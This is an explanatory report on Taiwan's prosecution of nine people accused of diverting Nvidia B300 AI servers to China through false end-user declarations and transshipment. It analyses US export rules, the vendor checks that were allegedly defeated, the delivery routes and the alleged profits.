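# Taiwan's prosecution of nine people over Nvidia B300 servers sent to China

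## The case, the servers and the US export ban

On 24 August 2026 the Keelung District Prosecutors' Office, in northern Taiwan, indicted nine people over the sale of AI servers to buyers in China. The servers use B300 processors, which US rules bar from China, made by Nvidia, the US company that leads the market for AI chips. According to the prosecutors, several of the defendants passed off an order for 130 servers as equipment for a data centre in Taiwan, and 74 of them went to Chinese customers. Taiwanese customs officers detected irregularities and stopped the other 56, the Taipei Times reported. The defendants include a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office and two sales managers at the Taiwan branch of Super Micro Computer Inc. (Supermicro), the US company that built the servers. The Next Web, in *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager over chips shipped to China* (2026), called this the first known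 criminal case against an Nvidia employee over AI chip smuggling. The prosecutors' account remains an allegation until a court rules.

### What a B300 server is

The B300 is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that performs a very large number of calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images on screens, but this ability also suits them to training and running AI models. A B300 server is a complete computer built around a set of these chips, with its own ordinary processors, storage and network connections.

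News reports on the case use "B300" sometimes for the chip and sometimes for the whole server. *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the servers as graphics processing units. The figures of 74 and 130 are numbers of servers, and the number of chips is considerably higher.

How much higher depends on the design of the server. In its datasheet *AI Factory Solutions with NVIDIA HGX™ B300* (2026), Supermicro lists eight B300 GPUs per machine, each with 288 gigabytes of memory. Together they hold about 2.3 terabytes, which matters because a model has to sit in memory while it works, and the largest models do not fit on a single chip. That machine uses Intel processors. Supermicro (2026) also sells a version with AMD processors, and it too holds eight GPUs. If all the servers in the case were of this standard eight-GPU design, the numbers come out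 as follows:

- 74 servers × 8 = 592 chips that allegedly reached China
- 56 servers × 8 = 448 chips that customs officers stopped
- 130 servers × 8 = 1,040 chips in the whole order

Supermicro sells these servers individually and in ready-made clusters, the largest of which in the datasheet has 32 servers and 256 GPUs. The 74 servers would be enough for two of these clusters, with ten left over. Supermicro markets the clusters for training foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots) and for answering large volumes of user requests, so a buyer of 74 servers could do serious AI work with them.

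The servers also need a lot of electricity. Each draws up to 15 kilowatts at full load, so all 130 would draw up to 1,950 kilowatts, not counting any separate cooling equipment in the building. They would fill 33 racks at four servers to a rack, as in Supermicro's own layout. Few sites can supply that much power without preparation, and the prosecutors allege that the data centre named in the order could not have done so.

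### Why US rules bar the chip from China

The US began restricting exports of advanced Nvidia chips to China in 2022, on national security grounds, and tightened the restrictions in later years. The rules identify chips mainly by performance, which the US Commerce Department measures with a score called total processing performance. The score is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second scores 600 × 8 = 4,800.

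In October 2023, the US revised its export rules to make a performance score of 4,800 the main threshold for data-centre chips. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, scores 4,992, and the much newer B300 scores several times as much.

Exporting a chip above the threshold to China requires a licence from the Commerce Department. The Taipei Times wrote that exporting such chips to China without a licence is illegal, while Associated Press reported that the B300 is banned from sale there. For the B300, the two descriptions amount to the same thing in practice, since a seller without a licence cannot lawfully ship it.

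US export law can apply to a shipment that leaves from Taiwan for two reasons. First, it covers re-exports as well as exports, so sending a controlled American product from Taiwan on to China requires a US licence. Second, the foreign direct product rule extends US controls to certain goods made outside the country with American technology or software. Nvidia designs its chips in the US but has most of its advanced ones made in Taiwan, so without such a rule a chip could go from a Taiwanese factory to a Chinese customer without coming under US law. The journalist 何 (2026) cited this rule in *輝達員工涉AI晶片走私案 九人遭起訴凸顯管控挑戰*, reporting that the servers stayed subject to US law even though exporting them to China was not directly illegal in Taiwan.

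Whether a sale is allowed depends on where the servers are going. A Taiwanese company may buy B300 servers and run them in Taiwan, but the China restrictions apply once the same machines are on their way to a Chinese buyer. Sellers therefore need to know the end user, which is the organisation that will run the equipment rather than resell it. False information about the end user can make a prohibited sale look permitted.

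In a separate case, the US Department of Justice charged three people under US export control law with conspiring to divert American-assembled AI servers to China (*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). The Keelung prosecutors are bringing their case under Taiwanese law, mainly for breach of trust and forgery.

### Which Nvidia chips the US allows into China

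For some time, US policy has been to block sales of Nvidia's best chips to China and license weaker ones, though the government has changed the cutoff more than once.

Nvidia designed the H20, the earlier of the two chips at issue, to fit within the US limits for China. Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the US government began requiring licences for the H20 as well in April 2025, which halted sales, and three months later assured Nvidia that shipments could resume. Prosecutors date the alleged Keelung export plan to July 2025, at about the time of that reversal. A Chinese company that wanted Nvidia's newest hardware that summer could at best hope to buy H20s legally.

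The H200, a considerably stronger chip, came next. President Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, arranged for the chips to pass through the United States on their way to China so that the US government could collect a 25% tariff. Technopolis News reported in *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) that the arrangement infuriated those in Washington who wanted to deprive Chinese laboratories of computing power.

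Very few H200s reached China at first. Jeffrey Kessler, the US under secretary of commerce for industry and security, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, reported the same testimony and noted that the total included Hong Kong. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, found that more buyers were getting licenses while deliveries stayed negligible, so a shortage of US licenses does not seem to have been the main obstacle.

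China's government had to agree too. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that in August it let in a limited number of H200s under import licences granted case by case. James put each company's US-licensed allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. The 592 chips in the Keelung case are few by comparison, but they were a newer type than any the US had agreed to license, and they allegedly went to China when there was very little lawful trade.

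On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, the acting chief executive after Huang's departure, said that Nvidia would no longer sell H200s in China. Reuters, in *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), reported that she did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent. Harvey Jones, Nvidia's new chair, did speak of national security "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

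By late 2026, the US had cleared the H20 and then the H200 for sale to China, but Nvidia had stopped shipping US-approved chips there. Neither approval ever covered the B300, which was under the ban when prosecutors filed their indictment in August. The US government has since tightened access further, issuing new export restrictions on 16 November, the day before Kress spoke.

### The sales chain

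Nvidia normally supplies GPUs to manufacturers such as Supermicro, which, as the Taipei Times explained in *Prosecutors seek to detain trio over AI chip smuggling* (2026), assemble them into systems for data centres. A local distributor takes orders from customers in its market and places them with the manufacturer. Customers may have their own data centres, but many rent space from an operator that provides the building, electricity and network connection.

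In the Keelung case a company stood at each of these points:

1. Nvidia designed the B300 chips and had to approve the order.
2. Supermicro built the servers and agreed to sell them.
3. Albatron Technology (青雲), a Taiwanese distributor of Supermicro servers, placed the order.
4. Flying Tiger Technology (飛虎), a company that sells servers, was the buyer and declared itself the end user.
5. Chief Telecom (是方電訊), a Taiwanese data centre operator, ran the site where the servers were supposed to go.

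Under the declared terms of the sale, Flying Tiger was to be the end user, running the servers at Chief Telecom's site. The prosecutors allege that Flying Tiger was a reseller and that the servers' final destination was China.

In a chain like this, Nvidia could not see for itself where a Supermicro server went after a distributor's client took delivery, so it relied on vendor checks: a list of customers allowed to buy its controlled products, a ban on resale and, for larger orders, a site visit. Those checks depend on honest reports from the staff and business partners who carry them out, and prosecutors have charged some of these people.

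### The defendants

The prosecutors published only surnames. *搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴* (王, 2026), a Central News Agency report, gives the positions held by several of the people involved. The table lists five of the nine defendants, together with the head of Flying Tiger, whom the authorities are still seeking.

| Surname | Employer | Position | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang (張) | Nvidia, Taiwan office | Senior partner manager | Indicted over the server sale |
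| Lin (林) | Supermicro, Taiwan branch | Senior sales manager | Indicted over the server sale and in the related case |
| Wang (王) | Supermicro, Taiwan branch | Senior sales manager | Indicted over the server sale |
| Lu (呂) | Albatron | General manager | Indicted over the server sale and in the related case |
| Ho (何) | Kuntai (昆泰) | De facto head | Indicted in the related case only |
| Chen (陳) | Flying Tiger | De facto head | Wanted; not among the nine |

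One of the other four defendants shares the surname Wang with the Supermicro manager, and another shares his surname, Chen, with the wanted head of Flying Tiger. Reports that "Chen" faces trial and that "Chen" is on the run can therefore both be right. Supermicro now calls its two sales managers former employees.

Reports also differ on how many people prosecutors indicted. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) gives eight in its headline, as does the Chinese-language report from the same news agency. The Associated Press and the Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網, in *輝達資深經理、美超微內鬼助攻！非法轉賣B300伺服器到中國起訴9人* (2026), reported nine.

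Eight people face charges of breach of trust and forgery over the servers. Prosecutors also brought a related case against Lin, Lu and Ho over money they allegedly siphoned out of Albatron. Lin and Lu are already among the eight, so Ho is the ninth defendant. Reports of eight defendants include only the people charged over the servers.

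## How the order for 130 servers was approved

Flying Tiger needed the consent of both Supermicro and Nvidia. Their rules for B300 servers set four conditions, which Focus Taiwan summarised from the prosecutors' statement:

1. The buyer had to be on Nvidia's whitelist of approved customers.
2. The buyer had to hand over documents on the end user and the end use, for both companies to verify.
3. The buyer could not resell the servers.
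4. For a large order, sales staff and technicians from both companies had to inspect the site and verify the intended use.

Prosecutors wrote that the defendants were "fully aware" that the companies had "rigorous internal control procedures" (quoted in Taipei Times, 2026). Prosecutors have a reason to describe the controls this way, because they accuse the defendants of deceiving the two companies, and it is easier to argue that a company was deceived if it had strict rules. *台湾、AIサーバー不正輸出事件でNVIDIA・Supermicroの関係者含む9人起訴* (三村, 2026) pointed out that the prosecutors masked the companies' names in their official document, so readers depend on news organisations to match each company to its role.

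### Flying Tiger's place on the whitelist

*輝達伺服器流入中國手法曝！機房、文件全造假 9人分工騙審查* (葉, 2026) gives a detailed version of the prosecutors' account. In February 2025, Flying Tiger's president and its de facto head, both surnamed Chen, allegedly saw large profits in reselling advanced AI servers. In this account, they and others whom prosecutors have not identified took control of a company in Japan as a staging post for shipments to China, then got Flying Tiger onto the whitelist.

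It is unclear how Flying Tiger got onto the whitelist. Focus Taiwan wrote only that it did so by undisclosed means. A subheading in 葉's article refers to insiders leaking the whitelist, which might suggest that someone at Nvidia or Supermicro helped. But according to the same article, the Chens began approaching their alleged helpers at Supermicro, Albatron and Chief Telecom in July 2025, when Flying Tiger was already on the list. If those dates are right, either Flying Tiger qualified without these people's help or one of them helped earlier than the prosecutors allege.

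Reports also differ on whose list it was. 王 and Focus Taiwan describe it as Nvidia's, while 葉 refers to a whitelist qualification for buying Supermicro's high-end servers. Both companies vetted buyers, so Flying Tiger may have needed approval from each.

Flying Tiger called for caution because it sold servers and the rules forbade resale. This did not disqualify the company, since a hardware seller can have honest reasons to run its own servers, such as renting out computing time. Its place on the whitelist showed only that someone had accepted it as a customer. To judge what it would do with a particular order, the sellers needed the end-user documents and the site inspection.

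### The end-user declaration

By July 2025 the Chens had learned of a Chinese buyer, and they allegedly began recruiting people who could get an order through Supermicro's review. One was Lin, a senior sales manager at the company's Taiwan branch. Prosecutors say he told Flying Tiger how Supermicro reviewed sales of advanced AI servers, so that Flying Tiger could prepare the right documents in advance.

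Lin also allegedly helped contact Chang, the manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office, to apply for an allocation of servers for Flying Tiger. Flying Tiger was already on the whitelist by then, but it still needed Nvidia to set aside servers from a limited supply.

On 8 September 2025 Flying Tiger's president filled in Supermicro's end-user declaration. According to 葉, he stated on the form that:

- Flying Tiger was the end user
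- the servers would be installed in Taiwan, in space that Flying Tiger was renting from Chief Telecom
- Flying Tiger would not export or re-export them to parties under US sanctions
- Flying Tiger would comply with US export controls

Many Chinese companies are not under US sanctions, so a sale to one of them might have broken only the promise to follow US export controls, and not the promise about sanctioned parties. The export controls bar unlicensed B300 sales to China whoever the buyer is.

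Prosecutors say the declaration was false on the main point, because Flying Tiger intended to resell the servers. 三村 also reports that, according to prosecutors, false information about the end user and the end use got the order through the sales review. The ban on resale relied on the declaration being true, but a company that plans to resell can still sign one. The sellers could find out only by checking the declaration against other evidence, which in this case meant the data centre.

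### Eight servers, or more than eight?

The companies' rule was to inspect sites for orders of "more than eight" servers, according to Focus Taiwan, or eight or more, according to The Next Web.

The Chinese wording suggests a threshold of eight or more servers. Wang Chao-yu's Chinese article (王), citing the prosecutors, gives it as 8台以上, and 葉 uses the same words. 以上 is often translated as "more than", but Taiwan's Criminal Code defines it as including the number before it, and prosecutors would normally use it that way. Focus Taiwan's "more than eight" is most likely a loose translation, since Wang shares the byline of that article too.

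An order for 130 servers required a data centre inspection under either reading of the threshold. The exact threshold matters more for small orders. A customer buying seven servers, which hold 56 chips in the standard design, would not have needed an inspection.

### The inspection of 10 September 2025

The inspection took place at Chief Telecom two days after Flying Tiger's president filled in the declaration. He attended with Chang, Lin and Albatron's Lu. According to 葉, a second man surnamed Wang, the de facto head of the trading company Long Wins, was also there. All five are now defendants. Other Nvidia and Supermicro employees also attended, but prosecutors say they were unaware of the deception.

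The presence of Long Wins' Wang is a little puzzling, because Focus Taiwan mentions him only in connection with a later delivery. He allegedly found a Chinese buyer for that delivery after hearing about the servers from the other Wang, at Supermicro. If both reports are correct, he already knew of the order in early September, before any server had changed hands.

Prosecutors say that Tsai, a project manager at Chief Telecom, helped to create the impression that Flying Tiger had rented suitable data centre space and that the servers would run in Taiwan. As proof of the rental, Flying Tiger presented a quotation from Chief Telecom as if it were a lease. A quotation only states what an operator would charge. It does not commit the customer to pay or the operator to provide racks or electricity.

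三立新聞網's *意外抓到內鬼！輝達、美超微高層串通「偷賣AI伺服器輸中國」海撈6億* calls the document a fictitious lease, which fits 葉's account if the article means the quotation. Flying Tiger does seem to have rented some space, but according to 葉, the rooms clearly lacked the rack space, power supply and network bandwidth for 130 servers. The Next Web similarly wrote that the company had never leased enough space for the hardware.

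The power shortfall would have been the hardest to fix. The full order needed about 1,950 kilowatts, or roughly 60 kilowatts for each rack of four servers. Racks in ordinary commercial data centres often have less than 10 kilowatts available, which is too little for even one B300 server at full load. An operator can rebuild a room to supply more, but that takes time, money and a firm contract. The servers would also have needed a fast outside connection to bring in data and deliver results to users.

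According to 三立新聞網's *輝達、美超微台灣高層涉盜賣高階伺服器 中國背後主導3藏鏡人現形*, some of the defendants also allegedly overstated power demand to get past the review. Presumably they wanted Flying Tiger's paperwork to describe an installation large enough for the order.

If the shortage was as clear as prosecutors say, it is odd that visitors from Nvidia and Supermicro missed it, especially as the rules called for technicians to attend. They may have missed it because the racks and electrical equipment in a large data centre serve many customers, and a visitor cannot tell by looking which of them a particular customer has rented or how much power it may draw. The visitors needed the lease to check this, but they had a quotation instead, and a Chief Telecom employee who was allegedly part of the scheme was there to vouch for the arrangement.

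After the visit, Lin and Lu allegedly submitted the false declaration.

### Albatron's advance payment

Supermicro also checked where a buyer's money came from. This was a serious obstacle for Flying Tiger, which prosecutors say did not have enough money of its own. The Next Web reported that a B300 server sells in China for around $1 million, close to double the American price. That implies an American price of a little over $500,000, so 130 servers would cost $65 million or more.

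Lu allegedly got around this problem by arranging for Flying Tiger to buy the servers through Albatron, which advanced the purchase money. Supermicro would then have received payment from its own distributor and had less reason to ask about Flying Tiger's finances. Distributors often give customers credit, so the advance would not have looked strange in itself. Prosecutors allege that the advance was meant to avoid Supermicro's review of Flying Tiger's funds.

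王 reports that Lu has confessed in connection with the separate charge over money taken from Albatron. This does not necessarily mean he has admitted anything about the server order.

### Chang's e-mail

The order still needed Nvidia's approval. According to 王, Chang e-mailed senior managers at Nvidia, telling them that the verification was complete and asking them to approve the order. Supermicro then agreed to sell all 130 servers to Flying Tiger.

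The prosecutors call Chang the core figure in the release of the servers. They allege that he knew the Chief Telecom site could not run them and hid this from his employer. They allege he also hid that Flying Tiger was short of funds and that the payment came from a Chinese company. The source of the payment would have damaged the application most, since a Taiwanese company buying servers for its own use has little reason to pay with a Chinese company's money.

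Chang's e-mail may have been literally true in one respect, because an inspection did take place. The case against him therefore depends largely on what he knew when he wrote it. Prosecutors have to distinguish him from colleagues they regard as innocent, who walked through the same data centre on the same day. If those colleagues believed the site was suitable, Chang could argue that he did too. The allegation about the Chinese money matters because someone who knew who was really paying would have had reason to doubt the whole application, however convincing the data centre looked.

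Chang's motive is also less clear than some other defendants'. Prosecutors say that Lin agreed to share proceeds with Supermicro's Wang, and that Flying Tiger's de facto head made millions of dollars. Neither 王 nor Focus Taiwan reports any payment to Chang.

Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, defended Chang under oath in a closed-door interview with the US House of Representatives on 2 December 2026. He said that he could not understand exactly why prosecutors in Taiwan had charged Chang, and that Nvidia's internal investigation had found no wrongdoing by him, according to DIGITIMES's *NVIDIA法務長國會作證 稱不解台灣檢方為何起訴涉走私案員工* (2026).

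Teter gave this defence under oath, which makes it stronger than a press statement. It also puts Nvidia in an unusual position, because prosecutors allege that Chang deceived the company, while its top lawyer does not accept that he did anything wrong. But Nvidia has an interest in the outcome, since a finding against Chang would reflect badly on its controls. Its investigators also lacked the prosecutors' powers to search homes and offices or to question people at the other companies, and evidence about Flying Tiger's money may well have been outside Nvidia's records.

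Chang's own account is harder to establish. The Next Web wrote in August that Bloomberg had been unable to reach him since his detention in July. Prosecutors say he was evasive about the order's details and tried to shift the blame, which suggests that he has not accepted their version.

### Why the checks failed

According to prosecutors, almost all the information that reached the people deciding on the order at Nvidia and Supermicro came from people involved in it. Flying Tiger's president declared the servers' end use, Chief Telecom's Tsai helped vouch for the site, and Albatron's Lu dealt with the payment. Lin handled the paperwork inside Supermicro, and Chang told Nvidia that the verification was complete.

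Several of them worked in sales. Lin was a sales manager, and reports describe Chang as a partner manager, a distribution manager or, in 何's article, a client manager. Such jobs involve looking after customers and helping their orders go through, so even an honest salesperson has little incentive to look for reasons to turn down an order of this size. Yet the two companies' rules gave sales staff a part in the inspection that could have stopped it.

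The checks were also much weaker in combination because they relied on the same people. As an invented example, suppose that each of four checks would miss a fraudulent order one time in five. If the checks are independent, all four will miss only one in 625 fraudulent orders (1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5). If one group of people supplies the evidence for all of them, an order that passes one check will probably pass the rest, and the chance that all four miss it stays close to one in five. The Keelung order looks much more like the second case.

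Sales incentives do not fully explain the approval. The inspection party included people from both companies who allegedly had no part in the scheme, and the order still went through. Even acting in good faith, they would have needed better evidence to detect the scheme. Someone outside the sales teams could have asked Chief Telecom's contracts department for the signed lease, without going through Tsai, and compared the power it allowed for with the 1,950 kilowatts the servers required. 三村 notes that the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers American export controls, calls for checks on whether a data centre is genuine to prevent the diversion of AI chips.

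If the prosecutors are right, the controls made the scheme harder to carry out. Flying Tiger could not simply order the servers and ship them to China. It needed help from people at Supermicro, Nvidia, Albatron and Chief Telecom, any of whom might have refused, made a mistake or talked. But the controls could not reliably stop collusion among the people who operated them.

Wang, the other Supermicro sales manager indicted, does not appear in the reported accounts of the approval. During the second round of deliveries, he allegedly worked out that servers from Lin's order were going to China and let Lin know he had. According to prosecutors, he then took a share of the proceeds instead of reporting it.

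Nvidia has since removed many Asian customers from its whitelist, so fewer companies can place such orders, but that alone does not change who vouches for the remaining customers.

The sellers' rules, as prosecutors describe them, also focused on the period before the sale. But Supermicro delivered the 130 servers in three stages, of two, 64 and 64, which left two opportunities to check whether the earlier servers were running at Chief Telecom. Focus Taiwan reported that the two Chens obtained the second batch by giving Supermicro's Taiwan branch another false statement.

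## How 74 servers reached China and who profited

Flying Tiger received the servers in three stages of two, 64 and 64. Focus Taiwan tracks them by delivery and the Associated Press by route, but their figures are consistent.

According to prosecutors, the first two deliveries, 66 servers in all, went to Chinese buyers in three batches. Fifty travelled through Indonesia, and the Associated Press says 16 went directly to China. Of the 64 servers in the last delivery, eight went through Japan and then Hong Kong to mainland China, and the other 56 never left Taiwan.

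| Delivery to Flying Tiger | Through Indonesia | Directly to China | Through Japan and Hong Kong | Stopped in Taiwan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (2) and second (64) | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 66 |
| Third (64) | 0 | 0 | 8 | 56 | 64 |
| All three | 50 | 16 | 8 | 56 | 130 |

In total, 74 servers (50 + 16 + 8) therefore allegedly reached China. The table combines the first two deliveries because it is unclear whether the first two servers travelled directly or through Indonesia.

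The Korea Times' *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report, gives the same split. All three news agencies worked from the prosecutors' account, so their agreement shows only that they passed on the numbers correctly.

The Next Web's short summary could mislead readers because it says the servers went to China via Japan and Indonesia but omits the 16 sent directly, more than a fifth of the total. 三立新聞網 mentions both Hong Kong and Macau, while Focus Taiwan and the Associated Press mention only Hong Kong, probably because the common Chinese expression 港澳 covers both territories.

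### Finding buyers in China

The two Chens at Flying Tiger already had a customer when they allegedly began planning the export in July 2025, but that customer turned out unable to pay. Focus Taiwan reports that Lu, Albatron's general manager, referred Flying Tiger to a Chinese buyer after the company had received its first two servers.

Distributors do not normally find customers for a client's goods, but Lu may have had a business reason to do so. Albatron had allegedly advanced the purchase money for Flying Tiger, which could not afford the servers itself. At the American price of a little over $500,000 each, the first two servers would have cost about $1 million and each delivery of 64 at least $32 million. Albatron might not get its money back if Flying Tiger could not resell them.

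The buyer for the second delivery was allegedly found through a longer chain of contacts. Wang, the head of the trading company Long Wins, heard about the servers from the Supermicro sales manager, also surnamed Wang. He then told Lu about another Chinese buyer.

Prosecutors have not necessarily shown wrongdoing by Supermicro's Wang up to this point. Salespeople talk to traders about large orders, and such a conversation could be innocent or merely indiscreet. It would look much worse if he told Long Wins' Wang that servers approved for use in Taiwan were available to customers in China, but Focus Taiwan's account does not establish what he said.

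Lu appears in both introductions. The Chens allegedly started the scheme and got their company onto the whitelist, but the customers for the first 66 servers seem to have come through their distributor. It is less clear who found the buyers for the eight servers from the third delivery.

### Indonesia and the direct route

Of the 74 servers that allegedly reached China, 50 went through Indonesia. Sending goods to their final destination through a third country, known as transshipment, makes a sale harder to trace because the Taiwanese export record may show only the first stop. To follow the goods further, investigators need records from the third country and may have to ask its government for help.

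Each extra stop adds freight charges and delay, and means more people know about the cargo. The route also offers less cover once officials know about it. According to The Next Web's *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* (2026), enforcement agencies had been watching the transshipment routes in this case for years.

The reported allegations do not explain why the defendants would send 50 servers through Indonesia if they could send 16 others straight to China. Perhaps the buyers wanted delivery in different places, or the people arranging the shipments did not want to rely on one route.

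三立新聞網 reports that people involved in the case forged customs declarations to get around the manufacturers' controls, but does not specify which shipments the forgeries covered. The prosecutors' case concerns what people wrote and said about where the servers were going. The Next Web observed that it involves no hacking or counterfeit hardware.

### The customs broker

One of the nine defendants, Yu (游), heads Chance See International, which provides customs clearance services. Customs brokers prepare and file declarations for importers and exporters. The declarations describe the cargo, its value and its destination, and officials use them to decide which shipments to examine more closely.

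Prosecutors charged Yu and the seven other people accused over the servers with breach of trust and forgery. Focus Taiwan gives Yu's position and the charges but does not describe what he allegedly did. 三立新聞網 reports forged declarations, and declarations are part of a broker's work, but it does not attribute the forgeries to Yu.

A broker relies heavily on the client's information, so an incorrect declaration does not prove that the broker knew it was false. If the case against Yu concerns the export papers, prosecutors will presumably need to show that he knew the information was false or helped invent it.

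### The company in Japan

The Japanese part of the scheme allegedly began well before the order. Wang describes the company that Flying Tiger took control of in February 2025 as a 中轉斷點, a transit point where the trail ends. Someone following the documents from Taiwan would find a sale to a Japanese business and might look no further.

The Associated Press reports instead that some of the defendants set up the company, so it is unclear whether they used an existing business or created one for the purpose. Either way, people connected with the sellers would have controlled both sides of the sale, and the Japanese company's apparent purchase would not have shown that there was a real customer in Japan.

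Japan was a plausible destination for AI servers because it has many data centres and US export rules treat it far more leniently than China. But Taiwanese authorities had previously suspected that Nvidia chips were reaching China through Japan, according to The Next Web, so shipments to Japan could still draw scrutiny.

Despite this early preparation, the company helped to move only eight of the 74 servers. The Taipei Times (2026) reports that the other 56 servers, planned for a third delivery, were also meant for a company in Japan, presumably the same one. If that delivery had succeeded, nearly half of the 130 servers ordered would have gone through Japan.

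### The shipment that customs stopped

The attempt to export the 56 servers failed when Taiwanese customs officials noticed irregularities. They asked for a strategic high-tech commodities (SHTC) permit, which exporters need for sensitive goods on a government list. Prosecutors allege that the applicants responded with imitation Supermicro web pages. According to the Associated Press, some defendants are accused of creating fake websites and falsifying information to evade export restrictions.

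A manufacturer's web page could help officials identify a server and decide whether exporting it requires a permit. Submitting a fake page is risky, though, because officials can check the real website or ask the company. The attempt failed, and the servers were still in Taiwan when prosecutors announced the charges.

Customs officials had an advantage over Nvidia and Supermicro because they had no sale to protect and could ask for a government document that the sellers' staff could not issue. Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs* quotes a Digitimes report that described the sellers' compliance system as "defeated from the inside".

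But by the time customs officials stopped the 56 servers, 74 others had allegedly left Taiwan or were about to, including eight from the same delivery. It is unclear whether officials had asked for permits for any of the 74. If they had not, the episode is better evidence that permit checks are useful than that customs applied them consistently.

Prosecutors allege that the 74 servers were sold to Chinese customers. The other 56 were declared for Japan but never got there, so any claim that they would have continued to China has to rest on the defendants' plans and on what happened to the earlier servers. The eight that had allegedly just travelled from Japan to China would be strong circumstantial evidence.

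Stopping the shipment was expensive for whoever had paid for it. The 56 servers were worth at least $28 million at the American price and about twice that at the reported Chinese price. Albatron may have borne some of this cost if it had advanced the money and Flying Tiger had not repaid it.

### The alleged gain of $21.2 million

Prosecutors put the illegal gain from the 74 completed sales at US$21,205,531, or about NT$675.18 million, according to 王. That is about US$287,000 per server.

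The $21.2 million is probably what remained after Flying Tiger had paid for the servers. The Chinese report calls it 不法獲利, meaning an illegal gain or profit. Focus Taiwan calls it "illicit proceeds", which could suggest the full amount that the buyers paid, but the servers cost a little over $500,000 each in the US, and nobody would go to this much trouble to sell them for little more than half that.

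The prices in the individual sales are not public. The Next Web noted that no value had been placed on the shipments, but it has reported a market price in China of around $1 million per B300 server, roughly double the American one. As a rough check on the prosecutors' figure, suppose that Flying Tiger paid $500,000 per server and sold each for $1 million:

- Sales: 74 × $1,000,000 = $74 million
- Purchase cost: 74 × $500,000 = $37 million
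- Difference: $74 million − $37 million = $37 million

The alleged gain is 57% of that difference. The remaining $15.8 million, approximately, could have gone on freight, Albatron's markup and payments to people who helped, or Flying Tiger may have sold the servers for less than $1 million each. If it paid $500,000 per server and had no other costs, a gain of $287,000 per server would mean it sold them for an average of $787,000. Market prices may also have changed between the alleged sales and The Next Web's report.

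These calculations show that the prosecutors' figure is plausible, because the known price gap was wide enough to produce a gain of this size and still leave millions of dollars for other people. They cannot confirm the figure, since the $1 million estimate comes from a single outlet and is not specifically about Flying Tiger's customers.

At the same rate, selling the last 56 servers would have brought in about $16 million more, for a total of roughly $37 million.

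Chinese buyers were apparently willing to pay this premium for machines without the manufacturer's normal support. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, argued that smuggled data centres were a dead end because their owners could not get them serviced, updated or supported. The Next Web replied that this might be true of a whole data centre, but that a determined buyer could maintain 74 servers without official help. Prosecutors describe at least two Chinese buyers, so each may have had fewer machines to maintain, but also fewer to take spare parts from when one broke down.

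### Who received the money

Focus Taiwan and 王 both report that the main beneficiary was Flying Tiger's de facto head, the Chen whom the authorities are still seeking. Domino Theory's *Taiwan chip smuggling indictments raise questions about corporate compliance and legal loopholes* names the company's president instead, probably by mistake, since he is also surnamed Chen. The Central News Agency reports are more reliable here because they distinguish between the two men.

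The man who allegedly gained most is not among the nine defendants. That could make the money harder to recover, and it leaves the court without his account of how much he kept and whom he paid.

Prosecutors say that Albatron advanced the purchase price and that the payment for the goods came from a Chinese company. These statements can both be true if the Chinese company's money repaid Albatron, or if it reached Albatron before the distributor paid Supermicro.

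Prosecutors say the defendants colluded "for enormous profit", but the reported figures do not show how much each of them made. News reports on the indictment mention no payment to Tsai at Chief Telecom, Yu or Long Wins' Wang, who all allegedly helped, but more is known about the two Supermicro sales managers.

### The deal between Lin and Wang

Supermicro's Wang allegedly got a share of the proceeds by hinting to Lin that he knew where the servers were going. According to Wang, Lin agreed to share the money to avoid exposure.

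According to the Chinese version, Lin agreed to share the money with Wang because Wang had found him out. Focus Taiwan's English version is less clear and can be read as saying that Wang agreed to share it. The Chinese version also implies that Lin had a share of his own to divide, but neither report gives its size or says how much Wang was to get.

Lin is accused of helping to get the order approved, and Wang of sharing in the profits after the sale was under way. But Wang was a senior sales manager at Supermicro, which had sold the servers, and most of them had not yet left Taiwan or had only just left. If he had reported what he knew during the second round of deliveries, Supermicro might have held back the last 64 servers.

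This episode is somewhat at odds with how the second buyer turned up. Wang had allegedly told Long Wins' Wang about the servers, which led to the introduction of a Chinese customer. He may have understood the purpose of that conversation, in which case he was helping with the sale before he asked for a share, or he may have worked out where the servers were going when he heard that a buyer had come forward.

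### The four false invoices

In the related case, prosecutors allege that Ho, a friend of Lin and the de facto head of Quintai Electronics (昆泰, also romanised as Kuntai), issued four false invoices to Lu. The invoices allegedly concealed a flow of illicit proceeds and led to the diversion of about NT$39.16 million of Albatron's assets, Focus Taiwan reported.

With a false invoice of this kind, one company bills another for goods or services it did not supply. The second company pays, and the payment looks like an ordinary business expense in its accounts. As general manager, Lu was well placed to get Albatron to accept such invoices.

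王 reports "more than" NT$39.15 million, which fits Focus Taiwan's figure after rounding. At the exchange rate implied by the prosecutors' server sales figures, NT$39.16 million is about US$1.2 million, or an average of about US$307,000 per invoice. The total is less than 6% of the gain attributed to Flying Tiger's fugitive head.

The invoices may have been a way to pay Lin and Lu for their help with the servers. Focus Taiwan's reference to illicit proceeds suggests this, as does the fact that a friend of Lin's issued the invoices. But the reports do not say how the three men divided the money, or whether any of it went to Supermicro's Wang. Adding the NT$39.16 million to the US$21.2 million could also count some money twice, because the same funds could have passed through both Flying Tiger and Albatron.

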